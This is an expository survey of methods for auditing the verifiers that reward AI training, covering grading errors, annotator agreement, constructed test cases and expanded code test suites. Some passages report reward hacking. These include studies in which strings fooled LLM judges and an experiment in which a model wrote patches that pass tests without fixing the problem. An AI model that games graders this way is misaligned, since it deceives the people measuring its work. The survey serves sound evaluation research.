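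Tiredness probably causes oversights in large grading jobs. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert needs 12 hours to grade one replication, which costs $1,200 at $100 an hour. Their average rubric has 416 requirements, which leaves under two minutes for each. Many requirements will take seconds because a partial replication plainly lacks the relevant code, but deciding whether a long program implements a method correctly takes sustained attention. Starace and colleagues treat human grading as ideal when they compare cost and performance, so their comparison doesn't account for slips. An auditor can look for slips by having the expert regrade a few outputs late in a session and checking whether the labels change. Shuffling the outputs keeps the expert from grading mostly one model's work while tired.

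Some wrong arguments are convincing. Luong and colleagues describe a proof that establishes A ≥ B and A ≥ C and then concludes that B ≥ C. The mistake is obvious when written with single letters, but the quantities in the proof were sums and roots of four variables, and the automatic grader missed it. The researchers warn that such errors are easy to overlook without a deep understanding of the problem, and this applies to human graders as well.

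Training may make convincing errors more common, since it rewards any output the verifier accepts. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) had olympiad medallists, problem writers and mathematicians grade competition proofs produced by AI models. It recommends treating a gap between automatic and human grades as a possible sign of reward hacking, where the model has learned to exploit the grader. This test fails when the experts also miss the error, because the audit then records the verifier's acceptance as correct.

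Experts are also unreliable near the limit of their knowledge. Someone grading research-level mathematics may not know whether a cited theorem applies, and has to guess if the form offers only "correct" and "incorrect". Fang and colleagues' "unjudgeable" label avoids this guessing, provided the adjudicator knows more about the topic than the annotator.

### More outputs or more labels for each output

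With a fixed budget, an auditor can label many outputs once or fewer outputs several times. Although labelling more outputs reduces the effect of chance on the measured rates, repeated labelling leaves fewer wrong labels, which can matter more than chance.

Suppose that the auditor of the verifier in the running example can pay for 1,000 labels. Each expert mislabels 5 percent of outputs, in either direction and independently of other experts. When two experts disagree, a third always gives the correct label. The standard errors in the table show how far a result typically varies by chance.

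| Design | Measured recall (true value 0.90) | Standard error | Measured false-positive rate (true value 0.02) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 outputs, one label each | 0.870 | 0.014 | 0.084 | 0.014 |
| 500 outputs, two labels each | 0.899 | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.011 |

With one expert label per output, the measured false-positive rate is 0.084, about four times the true rate. The verifier accepts 540 correct outputs, and the experts wrongly label 27 of them incorrect, far more than the 8 real false positives. Labelling 10,000 outputs once each would make the estimate look more certain but leave it at 0.084. Labelling each output twice nearly removes the problem, but requires about 48 extra labels to settle disagreements.

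The second design works this well only because the experts' mistakes are independent. If both experts are misled by the same argument, or trust the same wrong reference solution, they agree on the wrong label and the third expert never sees the output. Single labels are reasonable when the task is easy, or when the auditor only wants to rank two verifiers on the same outputs and the label errors don't favour either one.

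Fang and colleagues chose a design between the two, in which 30 percent of the outputs received a second label. This measures how often experts disagree, but it doesn't correct most of the remaining labels. The two annotators disagreed on about 19 of the 180 outputs that both labelled. At the same rate, a second annotator would have disagreed with about 44 of the other 420 labels. Of those 420 outputs, only the ones that the first annotator had marked as unjudgeable or low-confidence went to the third expert.

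## Disagreement among the experts

Two experts may label the same output differently because one made a mistake, because the guidelines don't decide the case, or because competent people disagree on the question. These causes need different remedies, but all three produce the same pair of labels, one "correct" and one "incorrect".

### Slips, gaps in the guidelines and real differences

An expert who misreads a minus sign and rejects a correct output will usually withdraw the label on a second look. A third expert, or a discussion between the first two, is enough to resolve a disagreement caused by this kind of mistake.

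Suppose the answer key has 1/3, the output gives 0.333 and the guidelines don't mention rounding. One expert accepts the output, the other rejects it, and neither has made a mistake. One adjudicator can choose a label, but another may choose the opposite one for the next rounded answer. The auditor needs to write a rule and apply it to every output of this kind, including those on which the experts happened to agree.

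Some disagreements persist however detailed the guidelines are. Two physicians may know the same facts and still disagree about whether advice to wait a day before seeing a doctor carries too much risk. A single label would record only the adjudicator's preference. An "undecided" label, or a graded one such as the share of experts who accept the output, records the disagreement.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) investigated why HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases they graded. Physicians had separately tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the graders disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases. When the only uncertainty was medical, they disagreed on 13.4 percent, about the same as the 13.2 percent for conversations with no uncertainty.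 Incomplete questions, which an auditor can repair, therefore seem to cause more disagreement than questions that medicine hasn't settled.

But these tags explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Slips may account for some of the rest, but no physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how many slips there were. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reread biopsies of borderline breast tissue and repeated their own diagnosis only 53 percent of the time. Regrading can reveal slips caused by tiredness. It also helps to tell slips from differences of opinion, because a slip will often disappear on the second reading, while a difference of opinion should remain.

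### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of outputs to which two annotators give the same label. Some of it would occur by chance. If both annotators marked 60 percent of outputs correct at random, they would agree on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this chance level, as a share of the largest possible excess:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

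Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is 52 percent, raw agreement of 96 percent gives a kappa of 0.92.

The same raw agreement can produce very different kappas. If the policy improves and the annotators each mark 95 percent of its outputs correct, chance agreement rises to 90.5 percent, and a raw agreement of 96 percent gives a kappa of only 0.58. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), human annotators and a judging model agreed in 86.7 percent of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.71. When Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify grading criteria, raw agreement was 80 percent and chance agreement 65 percent, so Fleiss's kappa, which allows more than two annotators, was 0.43. An auditor should therefore report raw agreement and the share of outputs marked correct alongside kappa.

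Neither statistic measures whether the labels are right. In the running example, 30 true answers differ from an incorrect answer key and 6 false answers match one. Two annotators who trusted the key and compared every answer with it perfectly would agree on all 1,000 labels. Their kappa would be 1, but both would be wrong about the truth of the same 36 answers.

### From agreement to accuracy

With further assumptions, agreement does give an estimate of accuracy. Suppose that two annotators are equally accurate, each labelling a share a of outputs correctly, and that they err independently. They agree when both are right, which happens with probability a², or when both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − a)². If they agree on 96 percent of outputs, then

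a² + (1 − a)² = 0.96

and a is 0.98. (The equation has a second solution, 0.02, for annotators who are nearly always wrong.) They are wrong together on only about 4 outputs in 10,000. The same calculation for Fang and colleagues' annotators, who agreed on 89.4 percent of outputs, gives an accuracy of about 94 percent each.

These estimates are close to the best case. When two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so 96 percent agreement means their average accuracy is at most 98 percent. But agreement sets no useful lower limit on accuracy, because both annotators may make the same mistakes. If a misleading argument fools both of them on 5 percent of outputs, and each independently misjudges about 2 percent of the rest, they still agree on about 96 percent of outputs, but each is correct on only about 93 percent.

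Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, make a similar calculation in medicine, using kappa to estimate how accurately specialists read test results. They too assume independent errors, and their simplest version also assumes that readers are equally accurate for normal and abnormal results. Without that second assumption, one level of agreement fits a range of error rates. If 60 percent of outputs are correct, 96 percent agreement could mean that each annotator rejects 3.5 percent of correct outputs and accepts no incorrect ones, or that each accepts 5.3 percent of incorrect outputs and rejects no correct ones. These two kinds of error would distort a verifier's measured error rates differently.

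Perfect agreement needs the same scrutiny. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) collected human labels for 5,556 answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, gave to mathematics problems. The two annotators saw the question, the answer key and the model's answer, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. They both labelled the same 200 answers and agreed on every one, so raw agreement and kappa were 1.00.

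Xin reports that the annotators disagreed more often than expected, because deciding whether two symbolic expressions are equivalent sometimes takes judgment. Xin also warns that the annotators may share a bias, for instance from similar backgrounds, shared unspoken conventions or sessions that weren't separate enough, and recommends a larger replication with blinded, randomised double labelling and adjudication rules fixed in advance.

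There are other reasons for caution. Both annotators saw the same key, so a wrong entry could have led them to the same wrong label. The sample is also small. If annotators generally disagreed on 1.5 percent of answers, they would still agree on 200 in a row about one time in twenty. Finally, the paper describes two annotators reviewing each answer but also a subset of 200 that both labelled, so it is unclear whether one or two annotators reviewed each of the other 5,356 answers.

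How much label errors matter depends on what the labels are for. A checker that required an exact match agreed with 75.9 percent of the labels, and one that ignored differences in spacing and notation agreed with 89.5 percent. A few wrong labels couldn't explain a gap that large. But on small numbers, a numerical checker agreed with 99.2 percent of the labels, and a 1 percent error rate in the labels could account for all the remaining disagreement.

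### Majority voting

With an odd number of annotators, an auditor can take the majority label. If three annotators each err on 10 percent of outputs, independently of one another, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or when all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Taking the majority vote of three labels lowers the error rate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. Two matching labels already decide the vote, so the auditor needs a third only when the first two annotators disagree. They disagree on 18 percent of outputs, which brings the average to 2.18 labels per output. In HealthBench, exactly two physicians graded 94.1 percent of the cases, so most of the splits that Borgohain and Mariathas studied are ties with no third vote to break them.

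Shared errors remove much of the gain from majority voting. Suppose that each of three annotators errs on 10 percent of outputs, and that half of each annotator's errors are mistakes all three make. The majority is then wrong on 5.8 percent of outputs, compared with 2.8 percent if the errors were independent. Adding annotators who share these mistakes barely helps. With five, the majority is still wrong on just over 5 percent of outputs, compared with 0.9 percent if the errors were independent.

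### The Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method that estimates each annotator's reliability without using the true labels. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they developed it to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers.

The method can start by treating the majority labels as true. From these it calculates the overall share of correct outputs and how often each annotator accepts correct outputs and incorrect ones. It then uses these figures to calculate the probability that each output is correct. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives a formula in which this probability is proportional to the overall share of correct outputs multiplied by each annotator's probability of giving the observed label to a correct output. The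 method recalculates the annotators' rates from these probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

Suppose that annotator A labels 95 percent of outputs correctly, B and C each label 65 percent correctly, and 60 percent of outputs are correct. A rejects an output that B and C accept. The odds that it is correct are

(0.6/0.4) × (0.65/0.35)² × (0.05/0.95) = 0.27

which corresponds to a probability of 0.21. The method therefore sides with A against the majority. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) describes the calculation as a weighted vote, in which more reliable annotators count for more.

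Estimating these rates takes at least three annotators if nobody knows any true labels. With two, the model has five unknowns (the share of correct outputs and two rates per annotator), but the labels give only three independent frequencies. Even with enough annotators, the general model often overfits small audit sets, according to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), which describes a simpler version with one error rate per annotator.

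The model also assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed, and that each annotator's behaviour stays constant. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, a response in this model depends on an item only through its true label, so every correct output is equally easy to recognise. That is unrealistic for proofs, and *HITSnDIFFs* (2024) describes the model as unsuitable when every question can be different. The extension GLAD (Generative Model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties) gives each item its own difficulty. An annotator labels an item correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is higher for easier items.

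The independence assumption can make the model give wrong results with high confidence. Suppose 100 of the 400 incorrect outputs in the running example contain a subtle flaw that A notices but B and C miss, and the three make no other mistakes.

| Outputs | True status | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Correct | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 300 | Incorrect | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
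| 100 | Incorrect | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

The majority labels mark 700 outputs correct. Measured against those labels, B and C appear perfect, and A appears to wrongly reject one correct output in seven. Further rounds don't change these estimates, and the method assigns the 100 flawed outputs a probability of 1 of being correct. In fact, B and C each miss a quarter of the incorrect outputs, but this explanation fits the model badly because the model assumes that they err independently. If they did, exactly one of the two would be wrong on about 150 outputs, and the data contain no such cases. The auditor could discover the mistake by reading A's reasons for rejecting the 100 outputs, but the model uses only the labels.

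### The alternative annotator test

Expert labels are expensive, so auditors may want a language model to supply some of them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for when this is justified. The model passes if it agrees with the annotators about as well as they agree with each other.

The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares that annotator's labels and the model's labels with those of the others. The model wins an item if it agrees with the others at least as well as the left-out annotator does, and the annotator wins if the reverse holds. A tie counts as a win for both. The model beats the annotator if its share of wins is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε. The model passes the test if it beats at least half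 of the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because a cheap label can be worth having even if slightly worse. The result depends heavily on this choice. Across ten datasets, the four models they examined almost always passed with ε above 0.3 and almost always failed with ε below 0.05.

Passing the test doesn't show that the model's labels are correct, because the test never compares them with the true labels. Calderon and colleagues prove that for tasks with discrete labels, a model that always predicts the annotators' majority vote gets a perfect score. If all the annotators miss the same flaw in a proof, a model that also misses it scores higher on that proof than one that notices it.

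*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that doesn't require the same people to label every item. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's and checks how much agreement falls. In the main experiments, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. One dataset, CIFAR-10H, has gold labels for its images, so the researchers could compare the test's results with the models' accuracy. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, 8 passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

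This is encouraging, but the average annotator on that dataset was right 94 percent of the time. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that the model shares with the annotators. It is also uninformative when the annotators hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random started to pass once agreement fell below 0.1 on Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that corrects for chance. The researchers recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

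### Keeping disagreement in the data

Some researchers object to reducing disagreement to a single label. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that disagreement on subjective tasks can be informative, and that models used as judges, which tend to agree with each other more than people do, may hide it. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping the full distribution of physicians' labels. A benchmark could then distinguish a model that is plainly wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians.

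Pooling annotators can hide a model's failures within particular groups. Omar and colleagues tested models on DICES-350, a dataset of safety judgments about conversations. Four models passed when the test pooled all the annotators, but only one passed when the researchers required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

A verifier that gives a binary reward must accept or reject each answer, even if the experts were split on it. Anyone calculating the verifier's recall must also decide how to count a rejection that half of the experts support.

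An auditor can keep the individual labels and still calculate error rates by counting each output as correct in proportion to the number of experts who accepted it. In the running example, the verifier accepts 10 of the 50 borderline outputs. If the experts split evenly on each of the 50, each counts as half correct and half incorrect. Recall is then 535/575, or 0.93, and the false-positive rate is 13/425, or 0.03. Both lie between the values for counting all 50 as correct and counting all 50 as incorrect.

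A gold label of 0.5 makes sense for medical advice if physicians would still be evenly divided after discussing it. It makes less sense for a step in a proof, which either follows from the earlier steps or doesn't. If experts split evenly on whether it follows, half of them are wrong, and the auditor should send the proof to someone who can settle the question.

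## Labels fixed by how the test case was made

An auditor who builds the test cases can know their labels without asking an expert. For example, if 1/2 is certainly the right answer, the auditor can rewrite it as 0.5, which is also right because the value is the same, or change it to 3/2, which is wrong. A verifier that rejects 0.5 has then certainly made a false negative error, and one that accepts 3/2 has certainly made a false positive error.

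Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing and use it on programs whose correct output is hard to work out. They change an input in a known way and check that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should.

### When the label is certain

The starting answer has to be right. It usually comes from the answer key, and a rewrite of a wrong key is also wrong. Rewriting the keys can therefore expose only 30 of the running example's 60 false negatives, those where the checker doesn't recognise the form of the answer. It can also expose the 2 false positives caused by a numerical tolerance, but not the 6 that repeat a wrong key.

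The change also has to do what the auditor intends. Adding 1 to a correct answer makes it wrong if the question asks for the number of primes below 100, but not if it asks for any whole number above 100. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, to use as deliberately bad labels. Of these, 16.4 percent were correct but had been rejected because the answer keys were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

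Rewording a sentence is riskier than rewriting a number because the new sentence may not have the intended meaning. *JevBench* (2026) tests whether models' decisions stay coherent when a question is paraphrased, translated or negated. A language model proposed 1,697 rewrites, and two models reviewed them. The reviewing models discarded 874, just over half, for failing to preserve the meaning or to state the exact opposite, and people only spot-checked the rest.

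*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) keeps a rewording only if a model estimates that the original and the rewording imply each other. For example, if "n is a positive even number" is reworded as "n is an even number", the original implies the rewording, so only the reverse check catches that the word "positive" was lost. Labels that rely on such filters are no longer certain, because they again depend on a model's judgment.

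### An audit of four mathematics checkers

Mathematical notation suits the method better, because many rewrites are equivalent by definition. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin started from 4,990 answers and applied 43 transformations in 14 categories, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction in unreduced form. Of these answers, 2,990 came from existing problem collections. Xin generated the other 2,000, mainly because sets and intervals made up only 0.1 percent of the existing answers. Four checkers run on the results produced 307,420 verdicts.

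One checker, a normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project, strips formatting and compares the remaining text. Another, a cascade, compares the text first, then the numerical values, and finally the formulas, for which it uses algebra software. The other two are configurations of Hugging Face's open-source *Math-Verify*. One reads LaTeX, the notation models usually use for formulas, and the other reads only plain expressions such as 1/2.

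The table covers the 31,266 rewrites that preserve meaning. The third column excludes categories outside a checker's stated scope, and the last column, calculated from Xin's counts, includes them.

| Checker | Rewrites it claims to handle | Accepted, of those | Accepted, of all 31,266 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 79.9% |
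| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 42% |

In the LaTeX configuration, 93.0 percent of Math-Verify's failures involved whitespace or punctuation. For example, it accepted the fraction 1/2 but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Cleaning up the text before comparing it would probably fix most of these failures, although Hugging Face had earlier attributed such failures to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX.

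The 93.0 percent also reflects how many test cases Xin made of each kind. About half of the rewrites, 15,704, vary whitespace or punctuation, and this configuration rejected 37.2 percent of them. It rejected 37.5 percent of the rewritten sets, but there were only 634, so they account for 3.8 percent of the failures. Whitespace is the first thing to fix if real answers vary in the same way, but the audit doesn't show that the checker handles whitespace worse than sets.

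Hugging Face recommends the configuration for plain expressions when keys are simple numbers, and both configurations together for model outputs. The low score of 53.8 percent for plain expressions is therefore weak evidence of how the library performs when people run it as advised.

### Why the cascade accepts 10,001 for 10,000

Xin changed whole-number answers by one to look for false positives. Three of the checkers rejected every changed answer. The cascade rejected all 1,081 changed answers where the key was below 10,000, but accepted all 206 where the key was 10,000 or more.

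The sudden switch comes from the cascade's relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand. For a key of 1,000, the permitted difference is 0.1, so 1,001 fails. For a key of 10,000 it is 1, so 10,001 passes. For a key of one million it is 100, so the cascade would accept any whole number within 100 of the key.

Overall, the cascade accepted 16.0 percent of the off-by-one answers, which is simply the share of keys that were at least 10,000. On a benchmark where every answer is below 1,000, the same test would give 0 percent. The threshold describes the fault better than the average does, because it lets a reader predict what the checker will do on other problems.

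### What a checker claims to handle

Xin decided which failures to count by using a contract matrix, a table of the categories that each checker is supposed to handle. Some checkers are designed to take a final answer that another program has already extracted, so it would be unfair to count their rejection of an answer still inside its LaTeX box as a bug. Xin reported changes such as adding a box, a unit or the words "The answer is" separately, as differences in specification. The checkers accepted between 0 and 75.1 percent of boxed answers.

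These assignments are judgment calls, as Xin acknowledges, and they affect the ranking. The normaliser isn't documented as handling sets or unreduced fractions, and it rejects all 2,696 rewrites of those two kinds. Its lead of eight percentage points over the cascade disappears when these rewrites are counted. Someone repairing the normaliser can reasonably leave them out, but a policy gets no reward for a rejected correct answer, even if the documentation excludes that kind of answer. The last column of the table is therefore closer to what matters for training.

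A checker's documentation can also justify rejecting an answer that looks equivalent to the key. If the key is the interval (1, 2), Math-Verify deliberately rejects 1 < x < 2. Hugging Face explains that a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise earn the reward by repeating the question. An auditor who treats the two forms as interchangeable would record a false negative, although the rejection is right for some questions.

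### Coverage and accuracy

Xin's audit also separates rejecting an answer from failing to return a verdict. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the verifier returns a verdict, and accuracy is the share of those verdicts that are right. All of the cascade's failures in the table are missing verdicts, and it returns no verdict on any rewritten set or unreduced fraction.

Ignoring coverage can make a verifier look better than it is. If a checker crashes on every wrong answer in some category and the auditor counts crashes as rejections, the checker's false-positive rate there is 0, even though it never judged an answer. Xin gives no rate for a category without verdicts.

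The distinction also matters for repairs. Xin describes the normaliser and the cascade as failing for opposite reasons. The published counts imply that they fail on nearly the same rewrites, which the normaliser rejects and the cascade leaves without a verdict. If the training code gives no reward to an answer without a verdict, both would give a policy almost the same rewards. But a developer would have to loosen the normaliser's comparison and fix the cascade's parser.

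Systems built from several language models can have far lower coverage. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which one model rewrites a solution as a chain of steps and others check each step. The system then certifies the answer or declines. In 90 attempts at problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one configuration certified 19 answers, declined 2 and ended in an execution error 69 times. Precision was high, at 94.7 percent (18 of the 19 certified answers matched the key), but the system reached a decision in only 21 of the 90 attempts.

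A recorded decline may not mean that a judge rejected the solution. In a separate run on 100 problems, 88 finished without an execution error, but in 52 of those the system failed to build a valid chain and no judge saw the solution. Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting execution failures separately from the precision of the certified answers.

### Checking the labels against people

Xin relied on the construction alone for the labels. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (October 2026), Li, Shi and colleagues had people check labels of this kind. In their tasks, an AI agent working on a command line sees sample inputs and outputs of a scientific program and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The verifier runs the new program on hidden inputs and compares its outputs with the original program's. The outputs can be tables, sound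 files or three-dimensional shapes.

After freezing the verifier, the researchers made 1,200 test cases from 100 tasks. In 400 cases they changed an output in a way meant to be harmless, and in 800 they introduced an error, such as a wrong unit or values from another input. The verifier rejected 6 of the 400 valid cases and accepted 3 of the 800 invalid ones. All 6 wrongly rejected cases were shapes whose surfaces the researchers had divided into different facets without changing the geometry. Only 24 of the valid cases involved shapes, so the verifier rejected a quarter of them, compared with 1.5 percent of valid cases overall.

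In a blinded review, two annotators then labelled 200 of the cases, one intended as valid and one as invalid from each task. They agreed on 192. After adjudication, the human labels matched the intended ones in 196 cases, or 98 percent. Measured against the adjudicated labels, the verifier accepted 2 of 100 invalid cases and rejected 2 of 100 valid ones. With so few errors, the true rate of either error could plausibly be between about 0.6 and 7 percent.

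The verifier and the intended labels were each wrong on four of these 200 cases, or 2 percent, so the intended labels alone couldn't have measured the verifier's error rate reliably. The verifier could have disagreed with as few as 2 or as many as 8 of the intended labels, depending on how many of the errors fell on the same cases. Its disagreement rates in the full set of 1,200 suggest about 2. If so, the verifier and the intended labels were mostly wrong about the same cases, and the audit without people would have missed those shared errors.

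The construction was least reliable for difficult cases. The researchers had marked eight of the 100 tasks in advance as high-risk, and people upheld only 14 of the 16 labels they checked from those tasks. Xin's edits are mostly simpler than changes to scientific data, so fewer of Xin's labels are likely to be wrong.

### What constructed cases miss

An auditor can only construct errors that someone has thought of. Before freezing their verifier, Li and colleagues tested it on 35,873 constructed cases and used the results to set its tolerances and improve its comparison of shapes. The finished verifier got every case right. It made errors in the later audit, which introduced changes that the first set lacked, including the different facets. The perfect score was also partly guaranteed, because the valid numerical cases in the first set all fell within the verifier's own tolerance. Those cases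 tested whether the verifier applied its tolerance correctly, but not whether the tolerance was sensible.

A list of known tricks is especially likely to be incomplete for judging models. An output consisting only of a colon contains no answer, so it is incorrect by construction. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that tried such symbols and stock opening phrases on several judges and found average false-positive rates of 14.6 percent for GPT-4o and 80.6 percent for Llama-3-70B. Another study searched each judge's own likely outputs for strings that would fool it, and found some that raised the false-positive rate above 90 percent on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Gupta and Joshi treat these rates as an upper bound because more realistic strings worked less well, but no designer's list would have contained most of the strings the search found.

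Constructed cases also don't contain each kind of variant in the same proportion as real outputs. Real answers may contain fewer of the variants that checkers reject, so their false-negative rate could be lower than the measured rates. Xin calls the measured rates a lower bound because real answers also differ from the key in ways that the audit leaves out, but those omissions don't guarantee a higher rate for real outputs. If whitespace and punctuation variants made up a tenth of the rewrites instead of half, the LaTeX configuration of Math-Verify would accept about 94 percent of them, not 79.9 percent. Removing the 2,000 generated answers lowers the normaliser's acceptance from 95.2 to 87.8 percent and puts it behind the cascade, at 88.3 percent. To estimate the error rate in training, an auditor has to measure how often each kind of variant occurs in the policy's outputs and weight the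 results accordingly.

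## Stronger test suites as the reference for code

The policy's own programs already contain mistakes in realistic proportions, but they need labels. When the verifier is a test suite, auditors often label the programs by running more tests. A program that passes the reward's tests but fails the extra ones counts as a false positive. Running tests takes little time, so an auditor can label every program the policy writes, not just the few hundred that experts have time to read.

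How the auditor combines the two sets of tests determines which errors the audit can find. Suppose the verifier in the running example is a test suite. The extra tests catch 7 of the 8 wrong programs that the suite accepts, but some of the extra tests are faulty and reject 8 of the 540 correct programs that the suite accepts. The auditor therefore counts 15 false positives, of which 7 are real.

The number of false negatives an audit finds depends on whether the label also requires a program to pass the original tests. If it does, the 60 correct programs that the verifier rejects also fail the larger suite. The auditor labels them all incorrect, finds no false negatives and reports a recall of 1 when the true value is 0.90. If the auditor labels by the extra tests alone, those 60 programs can pass and be counted as false negatives.

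### Generating extra tests

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, introduced EvalPlus, a system that expands the test suites of existing benchmarks. They applied it to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each.

EvalPlus first gives ChatGPT a task's reference solution and some existing test inputs, and prompts it for new inputs that might expose bugs, called seed inputs. ChatGPT can produce inputs that meet special conditions, such as being a palindrome, but using it to write thousands of inputs would be too slow and expensive. A simpler program therefore makes small changes to the seeds, a step called mutation. It changes a number by 1, removes or repeats an item in a list, or replaces part of a string. The program adds the results to the pool of inputs and can mutate them again.

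Some mutated inputs are invalid, such as a negative number where the task allows only positive ones. Liu and colleagues wrote a set of checks for each task, called a contract, with conditions such as n > 0. EvalPlus discards inputs that violate the contract. It then runs the reference solution and the program under test on each remaining input, and the program fails if their outputs differ.

The expanded benchmark, HumanEval+, has 764 tests per task on average, about 80 times as many as the original. Liu and colleagues ran 26 language models on it and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. The largest drop in pass@k from the original benchmark was between 19.3 and 28.9 percent, depending on k. Two open models that hadn't beaten ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on HumanEval+.

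The original tests missed a bug in one of ChatGPT's programs. The task was to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. The program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. With the small numbers in the original tests, Python happened to return the set in the right order. A new test with the numbers 6, 8 and 1 exposed the bug.

More recent work applies the same idea to repairs in large software projects, where the reference is a patch (a change to the code) that fixes the reported problem. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes TestJack, a system that examines a patch that has passed its tests and writes new tests for requirements the patch may violate. TestJack keeps a new test only if the reference patch passes it. It refuted 34.4 percent of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks.

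Rajan's own method compares the behaviour of two patches directly. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, reads the problem report, the reference patch and the patches under audit, and writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. It marks which of these inputs the report describes. The script runs once with each patch under audit and twice with the reference patch, so that inputs whose results vary by chance can be dropped.

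Rajan applied the method to patches that had been used to train a coding agent because they passed their tests. Of 873 patches whose text differed from the reference, 530 (60.7 percent) also behaved differently on at least one input. Only 169 (19.4 percent) behaved differently on an input that the report describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 and judged 60 to be wrong, 91 to differ harmlessly (for example, in output order or format) and 18 to be unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the report more closely than the reference did.

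An auditor could therefore report that 60.7, 19.4 or 6.9 percent of these patches were false positives, depending on which differences count. Even the lowest figure is uncertain, because a second model labelled 56 of the 60 patches as wrong, along with 32 others, and no person labelled any of them.

Comparing patches with the reference can also keep correct ones from being labelled wrong, because a model asked for wrong code sometimes writes correct code. Rajan had a language model attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by writing patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. It seemed to succeed on 14 tasks, or 28.6 percent. But on three of them, every passing patch was the reference fix or a trivial rewording of it, which leaves 11 tasks, or 22.4 percent. The 28.5 percent cited from Gupta and Joshi in the first section predates this correction. When Rajan hid the reference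 from a stronger attacker, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the reference fix.

### Invalid tests and unchecked inputs

A program has to pass every test to count as correct, so one invalid test is enough to reject a correct program. Suppose that each test has a 0.1 percent chance of being invalid, independently of the others. In a suite of 100 tests, the chance that at least one is invalid is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.095

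About 9.5 percent of tasks would then have an invalid test. With 764 tests, the average for HumanEval+, the share would be 53 percent. So adding tests to catch more wrong programs also increases the risk of rejecting correct ones.

Real errors aren't independent. A bug in the reference solution can invalidate many tests for one task and none for the others, so the same number of invalid tests affects fewer tasks than this calculation suggests. But on an affected task, the labels can be wrong for nearly every correct program. Gupta and Joshi report that 11 percent of HumanEval's original reference solutions were wrong. A system that takes its expected outputs from such a solution will reject programs that return the correct output where the solution returns a wrong one.

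An incorrect program can still pass however many tests the auditor adds, because only a formal proof covers every input. For example, a program that decides whether a number is prime by trying to divide it by every prime below 100 first gives a wrong answer at 10,201, which is 101 × 101. It would pass a suite of 10,000 tests that never goes above 10,000. Random inputs can also miss rare bugs. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, there is a 90 percent chance that 1,000 random tests will all miss the bug.

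A stronger suite can therefore pass incorrect programs and fail correct ones. To find out how often this happens, someone has to examine the programs on which the suites disagree.

### MBPP against MBPP+

Zhang did this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the July 2026 study mentioned at the end of the first section. Zhang used GRPO to train three small language models on 250 tasks from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. Zhang rewarded one copy of each model for passing the original MBPP tests and another for passing the extra tests from MBPP+, which EvalPlus generated. The copies otherwise had the same tasks, random seeds and amount of training. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main question and the analysis in writing before seeing any results.

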